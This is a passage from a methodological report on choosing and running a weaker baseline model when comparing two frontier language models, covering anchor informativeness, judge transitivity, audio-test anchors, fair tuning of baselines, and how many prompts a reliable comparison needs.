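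If the verdicts record only who won, informativeness has a ceiling, because the anchor separates two models only when one beats it and the other loses. With 20 models and an anchor exactly in the middle, 10 beat it and 10 lose, so it separates 100 of the 190 pairs, or 53%. If 19 of the 20 beat the anchor, it separates only 19 pairs, or 10%. The judges in this study could exceed that ceiling because they used a five-step scale, from a clear loss to a clear win. Two models that both beat the anchor still got different verdicts if one won clearly and the other only slightly.

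The caseworker could do the same by noting how far ahead of C each letter is. But judgments of the size of a win can be unreliable. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges using a five-step scale nearly always produced worse rankings than judges who simply picked a winner. Also, a caseworker judging whether A beat C by more than B did is already comparing A with B, and might as well compare the two letters directly.

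Checking informativeness takes little work. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated it from random samples of 10 prompts, and with three or more models, these estimates correlated above 0.86 with those from the full set. The caseworker can try ten prompts and count how often A and B get different verdicts against C. If both always win, C can still show that the test detects a large gap, but it doesn't help rank A and B.

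### When to use an anchor at all

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an anchor when it can be avoided. They recommend comparing every pair when there are up to three models and no natural reference point. For three models, this takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor. Using the weaker baseline as the anchor saves one comparison per prompt, but it's the direct comparison that would show which frontier model is better.

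They make an exception when the question already includes a reference point. A researcher with a new training method may only want to know how it does against the existing one. Similarly, if the charity uses C now and only wants to know whether A or B would be an improvement, C is the natural anchor. The results show how each model compares with C, but the charity shouldn't use them to choose between A and B. With four or more models, evaluators can still compare just the pairs that matter to them. They need an anchor only if they want to rank all the models and comparing every pair would cost too much.

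The best anchor also depends on which models are being compared. Gemma 3 27B did well because it was in the middle of those 22 models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say that an evaluator interested only in the strongest models needs a stronger anchor to match them. With just A and B to compare, the ideal anchor would be about as good as they are, so it would not be a much weaker baseline.

### Rankings that change with the baseline

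Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models in turn as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two of the rankings. Some of these changes are harmless, since two nearly equal models can swap places by chance. When the researchers ranked the models by comparing all pairs instead of using one baseline, and corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, Kendall's tau with the human ranking rose modestly, from 0.82 to 0.86.

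One of their examples matches the three-way design, with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo beat it 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time, which implies that GPT-4-Turbo should beat GPT-4o in about 55% of direct comparisons. It actually won 50%. Chance may explain some of the difference, but the example shows how a small lead measured through a baseline can disappear in a direct comparison.

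Indirect comparison relies on transitivity, and GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts violated it on 8.5% of prompts when all three models were close, against 4.0% when one was far behind. But these figures include violations that involve ties. If three letters deserve 8.2, 7.6 and 7.0, an evaluator that notices only gaps of at least one mark would tie the first with the second and the second with the third, yet prefer the first to the third. This violates transitivity even though the evaluator's only fault is that it misses small differences. When Xu and colleagues stopped treating near-equal preferences as ties, the rate of true cycles was 2.9% for three close models and 1.0% for two close models with a weak third.

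Other studies disagree about how common cycles are, partly because they count different things. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small judges rank 200 school texts and 200 student essays. They found practically no true cycles; nearly all the violations involved ties. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests judges on long answers to questions, reports true cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of these cycles could come from judges favouring an answer for its position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), cycles made up at most 1.7% of cases once the researchers dropped every verdict that changed with the order of the answers, although few cases remained.

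*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher rate of non-transitivity, 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. The study compared seven models' answers to each question and counted every answer that belonged to an inconsistent group, including groups with ties. With seven answers there are many ways to fall into such a group, so the figure is a poor measure of how often three answers form a cycle.

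### Why averaging doesn't help with one prompt

Researchers usually respond that inconsistent verdicts largely cancel out over many prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues justify using anchors on this basis, and the evidence mostly supports them. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found a cycle in the averaged results only when they reduced the test to a single judgment per comparison, with the answers in random order. In that cycle, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

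Brocai and Becker defend this reply most fully. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two nearly equal models should each win about half the time, so a judge that changes its verdict on them is behaving much as the formula predicts. Such changes add noise but don't push the ranking in one direction. A changed verdict between two very unequal answers is a more serious error. In their data, a judge's consistency on far-apart pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for its consistency on close pairs. They conclude that people worry too much about inconsistency on close pairs.

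That is a good argument about ranking a wide field, but the evaluator cares about A against B, which is a close pair. Brocai and Becker themselves accept that close pairs matter more when ranking leading models of similar quality. Gao and colleagues found that automatic rankings agree much less with human rankings when the models are close, even if the same methods work well across a broad field.

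With one prompt, the caseworker has a single verdict for each pair, so there are no other verdicts to offset an unsteady one. A low average rate of cycles also offers little reassurance, because the cycles can be concentrated in a few prompts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed a cycle, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one.

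That second figure is less worrying than it sounds, because eight summaries make 56 sets of three, and even a rate of 0.8%, spread evenly, would put at least one cycle in about 36% of documents. The results for one judge, Mistral Small, are more worrying. It produced no cycles in half of the documents, but in the worst one 17 of the 56 sets (30%) formed a cycle, which is more than coin tossing would produce on average. An evaluator with one prompt can't tell from the judge's overall record whether that prompt is one that leads to many cycles.

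Comparing A and B through C is least useful when there is only one prompt. If A usually beats C 95% of the time and B usually beats it 93% of the time, both will probably beat it on this prompt too, and the caseworker won't learn which is better. If A beats C and C beats B, the caseworker can infer that A's letter is better than B's, but reading the two letters together takes a minute and doesn't require assuming that preferences are transitive. If the caseworker then prefers B's letter, the three verdicts form a cycle, and the caseworker knows to look again before choosing a model instead of treating the first two verdicts as a clear win for A.

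## How to choose the weaker baseline

An evaluator who compares two frontier models directly doesn't need a weaker baseline to rank them. But a baseline can help the evaluator check that they can see a difference between models, measure progress since an earlier model, or decide whether a cheaper model is good enough. Each purpose calls for a different baseline.

If the goal is to measure progress, C has to be the earlier model. For example, if the charity wants to know whether upgrading from last year's version of A was worthwhile, C is last year's version, and finding no difference would be a useful result. If the charity wants to know whether a cheaper model is good enough, C has to be the cheaper model it would use, run at the same settings. In both cases, replacing C with a model that is more reliably worse would change the question.

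If C is only there to check the evaluator, the charity can use any model whose letters are worse than A's and B's by roughly the smallest difference the charity would want to notice. The small model that the charity picked for its low price is about three marks behind the frontier models, so comparing against it can't show whether the caseworker would notice a difference of one mark. A charity that cares about both price and sensitivity probably needs two baselines.

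### Six kinds of baseline

The previous version of A or B is the obvious baseline for measuring progress. It is often only slightly worse than its successor and tends to make similar mistakes, so it can also be useful for checking the evaluator. But a newer model isn't better at everything. Zhang, for example, preferred Opus 4.6's first pelican to its successor's. A's predecessor also doesn't show how much B has improved. Developers eventually withdraw old versions, and then nobody can repeat the comparison.

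Developers often sell a model in several sizes, and a smaller model from A's or B's family is a natural baseline for questions about price. Its responses usually have the same layout and tone as the larger model's, so the evaluator has to judge the content. The difference in quality can vary with the task, though. The smaller model may write a short letter about a deposit almost as well as A but do much worse when the tenant attaches a 30-page lease.

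An older model from a third developer belongs to neither A's nor B's model family. The drawback is that it differs from them in many ways at once. Its letters may be longer, look dated, and not reflect a recent change in housing law. If the caseworker marks a letter down for citing a repealed rule, that shows they check the law, but not that they can tell a clear letter from a vague one.

Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, so its version stays fixed. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, argue that researchers should start with small, open models because others can then repeat the work. Their argument is about research tools, but it applies at least as well to a baseline, which is more useful if it stays the same while other models change. The charity could also run such a model on its own computer to keep tenants' details private.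 However, people often run compressed copies of open models, so the evaluator has to record which copy they ran and how. Open-weight models are also not always weak, since the one that ran on a laptop drew the better pelican.

The evaluator can also limit a frontier model, for instance by lowering its reasoning effort or taking away its web search. This is the closest option to a controlled experiment because only one thing changes. The evaluator can also adjust the limit until the gap is about the right size. But there may be no gap, since a task such as writing a short letter may need little reasoning, and more effort sometimes makes the results worse. If the baseline is a limited version of A, one of the two frontier models, it is also as closely related to A as a baseline can be.

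A non-AI baseline could be the charity's old template or a letter by a volunteer. It helps the charity decide whether to use a model at all, but the evaluator shouldn't assume in advance whether it will win or lose. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) compared synthetic voices with recordings of human speakers. In blind paired comparisons, Tamil listeners slightly preferred one synthetic voice to the human recording, by 0.24 points on a scale from −3 to 3. In another test, where listeners had the human recording as a labelled standard, they gave an unlabelled copy of it 85 out of 100 and the same synthetic voice 71.

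For ranking models, the kind of baseline seems to matter less than how strong it is relative to the other models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 baselines, including GPT-4.1 Mini, which helped separate two models in 60.5% of comparisons. The figure was 59.5% for the full-size GPT-4.1 and 56.8% for GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest version. For o3 Mini, it was 61.1% at normal reasoning effort and 60.0% at high effort. Open-weight models ranged from 51% to 60%.

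### Anchors in listening tests

Audio engineers have included deliberately poor examples in their comparisons for over twenty years. The best-known method is MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". The International Telecommunication Union's standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes it. Engineers mostly use MUSHRA to compare codecs, which are programs that compress sound.

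Listeners can switch freely between the labelled original recording and several unlabelled versions, which they score from 0 to 100. The unlabelled versions include one from each codec, a hidden copy of the original and two anchors, which the testers make by filtering out the original's higher frequencies. The low anchor keeps only sound below 3.5 kHz, so it is muffled, like an old phone call. The mid anchor keeps sound up to 7 kHz and is less muffled.

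Anchors help listeners use the scale consistently and expose careless listeners. Testers exclude anyone who gives the mid anchor more than 90 points on over 15% of the recordings. But if more than a quarter of the listeners rate the mid anchor that highly on the same recording, the ITU advises against excluding anyone for it, because the filter may not have degraded that recording much. An evaluator of language models can reason the same way. If one caseworker out of eight rates C's letter as highly as A's, that caseworker may have missed something, but if four do, C's letter is probably good.

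The standard also recommends anchors with the same kinds of fault as the systems under test. A pilot by Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, supports this advice. They were testing speech codecs, some of them AI-based, which distort a voice instead of muffling it. Participants found it harder to judge quality when the anchor was a filtered recording, so they switched to one compressed very heavily with Opus, a common codec that then distorts speech in a similar way. The evidence is participants' feedback rather than scores, so it doesn't show how much the wrong anchor reduces accuracy.

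Varadhan and colleagues compared three synthetic voices in a Hindi test, using a filtered human recording as the anchor. The anchor scored 70.8, higher than all three voices, which scored between 64.2 and 67.7. The researchers think it scored higher because it kept the natural rhythm and intonation of human speech. For their Tamil test, they made the anchor from one of the synthetic voices by flattening its pitch, slowing it down and making it mispronounce, skip and repeat words. This anchor scored 20.1, well below the other voices.

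A baseline can also be unsuitable because its faults are of a different kind from those of A and B. Suppose A and B write well but sometimes leave out the deadline for a reply. Comparing them with a baseline that always includes the deadline but writes clumsy English would only test whether the caseworker notices clumsy English. To check for this, the caseworker can write down the worst fault in each of ten letters from A, B and the candidate baseline, and see how far the lists overlap.

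Varadhan and colleagues also question whether anchors are needed. Their very poor anchor didn't seem to change the scores of the other voices, so they suggest that testers could save effort by leaving anchors out. However, they used the two anchors in different languages, so they never compared their effects on the same recordings. Their argument is also about how an anchor affects other scores, while C is mainly meant to show whether the evaluator can see a difference, which it can do without affecting any other score.

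It is also better not to tell evaluators that one of the models is a baseline. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (Dick, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of eight students who trained on the same recordings, but only one group learned to call the filtered ones "anchors". That group scored filtered recordings over ten points lower when they served as anchors than when they appeared among other filtered recordings. The other group showed no such bias.

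### How large the gap should be

Before using C to check the evaluator, the caseworker should confirm that C is worse at the task. General benchmark scores are weak evidence of this, because the same weakness can matter a lot for one prompt and little for another. When Dick and colleagues added noise just before the sharp sounds in several recordings, listeners scored full pieces of music, where other sounds helped hide the noise, about 20 points higher than solo castanets and hand claps. The ITU recommends anchors whose faults don't depend much on the content. The caseworker should therefore try a candidate baseline on several kinds of letter, such as repair requests and complaints about rent, before relying on it.

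The gap between the baseline and the frontier models also shouldn't be much larger than the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Lechler and Balić (2025) tested how an anchor's quality affects the results in *MUSHRA-1S*. Listeners scored four high-quality speech codecs, first with a heavily compressed anchor and then with a better-sounding one. With the better anchor, the scores of the three lower-ranked codecs were further apart, which made those codecs easier to distinguish, but the scores of the top two were closer together.

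That exception could matter here because A and B are the top pair. Lechler and Balić think it probably happened because the original recording sounded so much better than both codecs. The caseworker has no perfect letter to compare with, so the same problem may not arise. Even so, the codec result gives stronger support for using a close baseline to detect differences near its own level than for using one to separate the two best models.

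The choice of anchor also reversed the order of two codecs, Stablecodec and ESC. When listeners scored one codec at a time, Stablecodec scored below ESC with the poorer anchor and above it with the better one. Repeating the test with the poorer anchor gave the same result. Listeners who could compare all the codecs side by side put Stablecodec ahead with either anchor. Lechler and Balić could not fully explain the reversal, but it is another reason to compare A and B directly.

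It is reasonable to choose a C that is worse than the frontier models by one to two times the smallest difference that matters. If the charity cares about differences of one mark, C should score one or two marks lower. If the gap is much smaller, C will often write the better letter by chance, and a caseworker who fails to separate it from A may have had no difference to notice.

### Using a near and a far baseline

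A single baseline can't test both whether the evaluator is paying attention and whether they notice small differences. MUSHRA uses two anchors, and the ITU suggests their scores be about 20 to 30 points apart. In an example from AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, the nine systems under test scored between 40 and 92. The low anchor scored about 25, clearly below all of them, and the mid anchor scored about 50, above the worst system.

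The charity could use its small, cheap model as a far baseline and add a stronger model as a near one. If the caseworker can't reliably tell the far baseline's letters from A's and B's, something is probably wrong with the prompts or the judging. If they can pick out the far baseline but not the near one, the test detects only large gaps. If they can pick out both, a tie between A and B over many prompts suggests that any gap between them is smaller than their lead over the near baseline.

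Adding the second baseline doubles the number of comparisons for 40 prompts from 120 to 240, because three models make three pairs and four models make six. The charity can avoid most of the extra work by using the far baseline on only every fifth prompt and never comparing the two baselines with each other. It then needs 120 comparisons among A, B and the near baseline, plus 16 between the frontier models and the far baseline, for a total of 136.

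Choosing a baseline well can matter more than adding others. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked models using one randomly chosen baseline, or anchor, Kendall's tau with the full ranking averaged 0.92, compared with 0.82 when the anchor was the strongest model, which was the worst choice. Using all 22 anchors instead of one random anchor can raise tau by at most 0.08, to 1, so avoiding the worst anchor helped more than adding 21 others could.

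### Running the baseline fairly

A very weak baseline makes the two frontier models look closer together on the retention ratio and makes each one's lead over the baseline look larger. A good baseline has the same effect if the evaluator runs it badly. This has repeatedly led researchers to overstate progress. One of the best-documented cases concerns optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training.

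AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, and many papers have claimed that a newer one trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each one separately, and found that many earlier papers had used a poorly tuned AdamW. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only AdamW's learning rate, the size of each adjustment, made training up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer no better than a well-tuned AdamW could have looked twice as fast. Compared with the tuned version, none of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

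Giving every optimizer the same settings would have made the comparison unfair. The best value for one setting, weight decay, was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, one of the alternatives, so any shared value would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Careful testers can still disagree about which optimizer is best. A similar study by Semenov and colleagues ranked some of the same optimizers differently, and Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to that study's smaller training batches.

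Evaluators make the same mistake when they compare language models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on improving models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. One paper reported that even random rewards raised a model's score on a maths test by 21.4 percentage points. Most of the seven gave the original model a much lower score than its developer or other evaluators had published. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original did when run correctly. Simple changes such as using the recommended temperature (which controls how random the answers are), allowing longer outputs and including a few worked examples in the prompt could produce much of the apparent improvement without any training. Chandak and colleagues accept that some of their comparisons weren't fully fair, because the published score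 came from a prompt with worked examples and the paper's score didn't.

Seven popular papers aren't a representative sample, but Stoltz and colleagues cite a larger review by McGreivy and Hakim with a similar result. It covered 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated the performance of the standard methods. Stoltz and colleagues also point out that researchers usually choose the competitors, run them and decide which benchmarks to report. Each of these choices can favour the new model.

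The charity should give C the same prompt, documents, tools and number of attempts as A and B. Settings such as temperature should follow each developer's recommendations, even if these differ between models. If the caseworker rewrites the prompt three times to get a better letter from A, they should spend as much effort on C. The exception is a baseline limited on purpose, which should differ only in that limit. To check that C is running properly, the caseworker can look for letters that stop mid-sentence or contain stray code. They can also run C on a few questions from a public benchmark and see whether it does about as well as its published score suggests.

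### Length, version and family

C's letter about the deposit was so far over the word limit that the caseworker could have ranked it last without reading it, so it hardly tested whether they could judge the writing. To find a baseline whose letters are similar to A's and B's in length and format, the caseworker can count the words, headings and bullet points in ten letters from each candidate. If one candidate's letters are usually much longer than A's and B's, picking another candidate is better than shortening the letters by hand, which would leave the caseworker judging their own edits.

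Other people should also be able to repeat the comparison with the same baseline. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the charity should record the exact version, the settings and the date, and keep every answer. It can test this record by asking a colleague to use it to produce C's letters again. The wording will probably differ, but the typical length and faults should be similar.

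If C is related to one of the frontier models, it can bias the comparison for or against that model. For example, if C and A share a developer, their letters may have similar phrasing, which makes B's letter stand out. That could help B if the caseworker finds the shared phrasing tiresome, or hurt B if its letter looks odd beside two similar ones. The same can happen if another company developed C but trained it on A's answers. To test for this, the caseworker can compare the same letters from A and B again, this time alongside letters from an unrelated baseline, and see whether the verdicts between A and B change.

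Few candidates will meet every criterion. When the evaluator compares A and B directly, choosing a baseline from the same model family as A or B is usually less of a problem than choosing one that is too weak, too strong, or makes the wrong kinds of mistakes. A shared family matters more when the evaluator ranks A and B by how they do against C, the baseline.

### A ten-prompt pilot

For a check on the evaluator, a short pilot is enough to rule out bad candidates:

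1. Decide on the smallest difference between A and B that would matter.
2. Choose two or three candidates of different kinds.
3. Run A, B and the candidates on ten prompts that cover the usual work, and fix any technical problems.
4. Hide the models' names, score every answer, and compare each candidate's answers with those of A and B. Note the length and worst fault of each answer.
5. Reject candidates that win about half the time, lose every time by a wide margin, or have faults that A and B never have.
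6. Record the version and settings of the best remaining candidate, and use new prompts for the real comparison.

Even ten prompts are often enough to identify the worst baselines. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' ten-prompt samples, the strongest and weakest models were consistently among the three least informative anchors.

Suppose the charity wants to know whether the caseworker would notice a difference of one mark out of ten. It tries three candidates: the previous version of A, an open-weight model from a third developer, and its small, cheap model. There are ten prompts, two each about deposits, repairs, rent increases, eviction notices and noisy neighbours. Comparing each candidate with both frontier models on every prompt takes 60 comparisons.

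On the first run, three of the open-weight model's letters stop mid-sentence because the caseworker has set the output limit too low. With those letters included, the model averages 5.6. The caseworker raises the limit and runs the model again on all ten prompts, and its average rises to 6.8. A and B average 8.2 and 7.8, or 8.0 together, so the wrong limit had doubled the gap from 1.2 to 2.4 marks. A's and B's letters are usually about 180 words long, and their most common fault is a missing date for a reply. The final results are:

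| Candidate | Average mark | Lost to A | Lost to B | Typical length | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version of A | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 175 words | No date for a reply |
| Open-weight model | 6.8 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 190 words | No date for a reply |
| Small, cheap model | 5.0 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 300 words | Threatens court too soon |

The previous version of A is too close to A in quality. Even if the two were equally good, the previous version would lose at least six of ten comparisons about 38% of the time. It would be a good baseline for measuring progress, but if the caseworker couldn't tell its letters from A's, the charity wouldn't know whether the caseworker had missed a real difference. The small, cheap model is too easy to tell apart, because the caseworker can identify its letters by length alone.

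The open-weight model is the best choice. Its letters are about one mark worse than A's and B's, but they are similar in length and share the same common fault. A model as good as A would lose nine or more of ten comparisons only about 1% of the time. The charity uses the open-weight model as its near baseline on every prompt and the small, cheap model as a far baseline on every fifth prompt. The far baseline also gives it some evidence about whether the better models are worth their price.

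The pilot gives only a rough estimate of the gap. If the difference in marks has a standard deviation of 1.2 from prompt to prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the open-weight model's gap runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 marks. The charity also picked this model partly because its gap looked right in the pilot, and that could have been luck. If the gap is only 0.3 marks on the new prompts, the model is too close to the frontier models for the charity to use it to check whether the caseworker notices a one-mark difference, and the charity needs a weaker near baseline.

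## What one prompt can show, and how many are needed

The charity's pilot used ten prompts just to choose a baseline, but many published comparisons of frontier models use only one. One prompt is enough to answer some questions. If A's letter states the sum and sets a date for a reply, we know A can write such a letter. If C's letter threatens court in its second sentence, we know C sometimes does that. The caseworker can also describe how the three letters differ, and can send the best one if they only need a letter for this tenant.

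One prompt can't show that A is generally better than B, or that A makes a particular mistake more often. Suppose both models leave out the date in 30% of their letters. On any prompt, the chance that exactly one leaves it out is 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so the caseworker will often see a difference between two models that make the mistake equally often.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about safety tests, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. If testers can reproduce a harmful answer, that is strong evidence that the model can produce it, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that it can't. The same applies to ordinary faults. If a model threatens court action in 1% of its letters, the caseworker needs to read 299 letters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such threat.

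One success can be strong evidence if the task is hard enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. A failure on the same problem would be almost no evidence, because everyone would expect it. One good deposit letter is very weak evidence, because any of the three models could sometimes write one.

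### Psychology's warning about single examples

Psychologists have worried about this problem since at least the 1950s. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), Egon Brunswik accused the field of a "double standard" because researchers chose their participants carefully but generalised freely from whatever material they had shown them.

*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes how testing only one example of each group confused research on child witnesses. Some studies found that people trusted children's testimony less than adults', some found that they trusted it more, and some found no difference. Most of these studies had used one child and one adult, reading from the same script. Wells and two other colleagues then had 294 people judge the credibility of 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied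 far more within each age group than between groups, and a random eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a random adult. Most of the earlier studies had therefore shown only whether one particular child was more convincing than one particular adult.

Wells and Windschitl are less concerned when every group in an experiment gets the same material, as A, B and C do when they get the same prompt. The result still might not hold for other prompts. But their main warning does apply to the answers, because one letter stands for everything A might have written, just as one child stood for all children. The caseworker can't tell whether A is better at this task or happened to write a better letter.

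### Where the variation comes from

If the caseworker repeated the comparison, the verdict could change because of randomness in the models' output, the wording of the prompt, the choice of task, or the caseworker's inconsistency.

Even frontier models' answers vary by chance. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), models analysed data to decide whether financial returns were predictable. Given the same data twice, Opus reached different conclusions 12% of the time, Sol 15% and Terra 20%. Weaker models can be much more erratic. Three runs of Qwen3-32B, an open model, all agreed on only 45% of the datasets with no pattern and 15% of those with a weak one. A single answer from C may therefore be even less representative than one from A.

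How much results vary by chance also depends on the task. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran the model Astra Max five more times on each of 29 science tasks. Four tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between runs of the same task, and on one task every scored run submitted the same ranking. An evaluator who sees only one answer can't tell how much the answers to that task vary.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 answers from each model to each wording. The choice of model explained 41% of the variance in how original the ideas were, the wording 36%, and chance 11%. The other 12% came from wordings that suited some models better than others. For the number of ideas, wording explained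 only 4% of the variance and chance 34%. Some wordings did more than rephrase the request, for example by telling the model to act as a highly creative person.

A wording that helps A and B equally doesn't affect the gap between them. But the 12% of variance from wordings that favour particular models and the 11% from chance can mislead the caseworker. Together they account for more than half as much variance as the choice of model does, even though these 12 models ranged from the small Mistral Nemo to Gemini 3 Pro. Two frontier models are usually much closer, so the effects of chance and wording can easily exceed the real difference.

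The evaluator can matter more than any of this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, traced the sources of error in several kinds of test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, about 80% of the error came from the choice of questions and under 3% from their wording. When three judges rated the safety of answers, 44% of the error came from some judges being stricter than others, and 17% from disagreements about particular answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that the same judge can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt. A caseworker can check their own consistency by marking a few letters again a week later.

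### More prompts or more answers

An evaluator can collect more evidence by trying new prompts or by asking for more answers to the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing the two. If A and B each give K answers to each of n prompts, the variance of the average difference between their marks is

ω²/n + σ²/(nK)

If the caseworker collected thousands of letters from A and B on one prompt, the average gap between their marks would settle at some value. The first term, ω², is the variance of this value across prompts. The second, σ², is the variance of the gap around this value when the caseworker compares just one letter from each model. It includes random variation in both models' output and any inconsistency in the caseworker's marking.

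The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. With ω² = 1 and σ² = 4, and marks out of ten, it works out as follows:

| Prompts | Answers per model to each prompt | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2.2 marks |
| 1 | 20 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1.1 marks |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.5 marks |
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 | 0.3 marks |

With one prompt and one letter from each model, even a two-mark lead could easily be luck. Twenty letters from each model on the same prompt halve the error, but no number of letters can bring it below 1.0, because the caseworker is only learning more about that prompt. Spreading the same 20 letters over 20 prompts reduces the error to 0.5. For a fixed number of letters, σ²/(nK) stays the same and ω²/n shrinks with every new prompt, so new prompts are the better use of the caseworker's time. If the charity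 has only 20 suitable prompts, asking for five letters on each still reduces the error. Repeated answers also suit an evaluator who cares about only one prompt, because the variation between prompts is then irrelevant.

The four-to-one ratio between σ² and ω² is realistic for some tasks. Wang measured both across many benchmarks and found that chance in the answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, σ² was typically more than four times ω². Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the ratio may differ for letters.

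Repeated runs can help much less than they do in the caseworker's example. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that they could narrow the confidence intervals on a set of coding tasks by at most 23%, compared with 55% in that example. On MMLU, Messing found that running every question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget on new questions first.

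Giving A and B the same prompts also reduces the error, because neither model gets an easier set. Wang estimates that if two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 coding problems, and an evaluator compares only their total scores, the scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

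The formula assumes that the prompts are independent of one another, and prompts on the same subject often aren't. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. Ten rewordings of the charity's deposit prompt provide much closer to one prompt's worth of evidence than ten, and ten different deposit disputes are still less varied than ten requests from across the charity's work.

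Miller advises against turning the temperature down to reduce chance, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the results vary more from one question to another. In one of Miller's examples, with true-or-false questions, it triples the variance between questions. A letter written at a temperature the charity won't use is also poor evidence about the letters it will get.

More prompts also don't remove an evaluator's consistent preferences. If the caseworker always favours warm letters, using 500 prompts will give a precise result that still reflects that preference. Messing found that ordinary confidence intervals become less trustworthy as a test grows, because they narrow with every new item while the error from the choice of judge and wording remains.

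### The sign test and sample sizes

If the caseworker records only which letter was better, the sign test is the simplest way to check whether luck could explain the result. The caseworker leaves out ties, counts each model's wins, and calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided. A coin would favour A in a single comparison half the time, so one win proves nothing. The chance of A winning every comparison by luck is 1/4 for two, 1/8 for three, 1/16 for four and 1/32, or about 0.03, for five. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. Five wins out of five meet that threshold, but eight out of ten narrowly miss it, with a p-value of 0.055.

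These p-values are one-sided, which assumes the caseworker decided in advance which model they expected to win. That makes sense for C, so losing five out of five is reasonable evidence that C is worse. For A and B, the caseworker probably had no such expectation and would have been just as impressed by five wins for B. The p-value then doubles to 0.06, and it takes six straight wins to get back to 0.03. The wins also have to come from different prompts, because five wins on the same prompt suggest only that A is better at that prompt.

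The better model will usually lose some comparisons, and the caseworker then needs far more comparisons to detect its advantage. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many decided comparisons (those that aren't ties) would give an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test. The last column shows how many prompts are needed if one comparison in five is a tie, as in the charity's first 40 prompts.

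| A's true win rate, ignoring ties | Decided comparisons needed | Prompts needed with 20% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 772 |
| 60% | 153 | 192 |
| 65% | 67 | 84 |
| 70% | 37 | 47 |
| 75% | 23 | 29 |

In those 40 prompts, A won 18 of 32 decided comparisons, or 56%. If the two models were equally good, A would still win at least 18 about 30% of the time. If 56% is A's true win rate, the charity would need about 400 decided comparisons to have a good chance of showing that A is better. Comparing A and B through an anchor takes even more prompts, because A and B often get the same verdict against it. For a 55% win rate, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that it takes 1,012 prompts with their most informative anchor and 1,372 with o3, their least informative, both more than the 750 prompts in their whole test.

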